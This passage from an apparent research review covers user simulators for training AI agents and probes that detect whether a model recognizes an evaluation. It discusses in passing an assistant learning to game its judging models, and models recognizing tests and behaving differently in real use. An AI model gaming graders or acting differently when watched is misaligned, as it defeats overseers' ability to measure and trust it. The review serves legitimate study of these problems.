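|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator vs. trained with role-playing | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

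Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score in that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 but made no detectable difference to people. In the fine-tuned simulator, the same assistant scored 72.9, compared with 60.9 for the untrained assistant. Testing an agent with an unfamiliar simulator can therefore reveal part of the problem, but here it would still have predicted an improvement that people didn't notice. The assistant may also have learned to get high scores from the judging models, but that can't explain why only one of the two trained assistants did better with people, because both had the same judges.

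Using a larger role-playing model to simulate users helped only slightly. On an automatic test built from real conversations, the assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter role-playing model beat the untrained assistant 63.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the one trained with a 14-billion-parameter model. With fine-tuned simulators of the same two sizes, the win rates were 75.0% and 68.4%, respectively. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger model writes more fluently but doesn't become more like a typical user unless it learns from what users write.

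Fine-tuning on human messages doesn't always produce a realistic simulated user. Zhou and colleagues tested four models built to imitate people, and none matched real people. One, UserLM-8B, scored 62 out of 100 for overall similarity to people, while the best general model scored 76. Comparing one group of people with another gave a score of 93. The researchers attribute the specialized models' results to their weak grasp of complex instructions. That weakness would matter more when simulating a customer with a detailed brief than when simulating the users in the writing study, who only had a general aim.

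*MIMESIS* (2026) builds a user simulator by combining human conversations with explicit training in 13 realistic behaviors. In tests with nine other simulated users, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. Their advantage was therefore not limited to the simulator they trained with, but the tests did not measure how they would do with people.

Agents trained with predictable simulated users can come to rely on that predictability, much as Jakobi and colleagues' robot controllers learned to turn exactly ninety degrees in a noise-free simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the temperature of the language model playing the user, a setting that controls how random its replies are. An agent trained with a low-temperature, nearly deterministic user earned more reward in training than one trained with a high-temperature user,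 but the second agent eventually did better when a different model played the user. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) extends the use of randomness beyond simulated users by applying domain randomization to agents that use tools.

### Recognizing a test

There is little evidence about how simulated training changes these agents internally. The experiments with ZeroSearch, DreamGym and simulated users measured performance, not activations. The closest research is on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use.

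*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a simple probe for it. The researchers gave models 203 pairs of prompts, one from an evaluation and one from deployment, and computed a direction for each layer $\ell$:

$$d_\ell = \frac{\bar h_\ell^{\text{eval}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{deploy}}}{\|\bar h_\ell^{\text{eval}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{deploy}}\|}$$

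Here $\bar h_\ell$ is the layer's average activation for each kind of prompt. Projecting a new activation onto $d_\ell$ gives a score that may separate evaluation from deployment.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports results for such probes on 35 open models. The best result was an AUROC of 0.86, meaning a randomly chosen evaluation example scored above a randomly chosen deployment example 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes usually worked best slightly before the middle of the network.

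Some of this information is present before a model is trained as an assistant or agent. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes could separate the two contexts in base models, which had only learned to predict text. The probes became more accurate after supervised fine-tuning and changed little in later training. As the models represented the difference better, they also tended to mention more often that they were being evaluated.

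*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns that models may easily recognize current deception tests as artificial, in which case the results may not predict how they behave in real use. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that adding the probed direction to the activations of three models hardly changed their behavior. Each intervention changed only one layer, so the models may still use the information in some other form.

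These results do not link evaluation awareness to simulator fidelity, because the probes compare evaluation with deployment rather than simulators of different fidelity. ZeroSearch's six simulators could be used to test for a link directly. Researchers could probe how strongly each trained agent represents the difference between simulated documents and those from Google, then check whether agents with stronger representations also search differently on Google.
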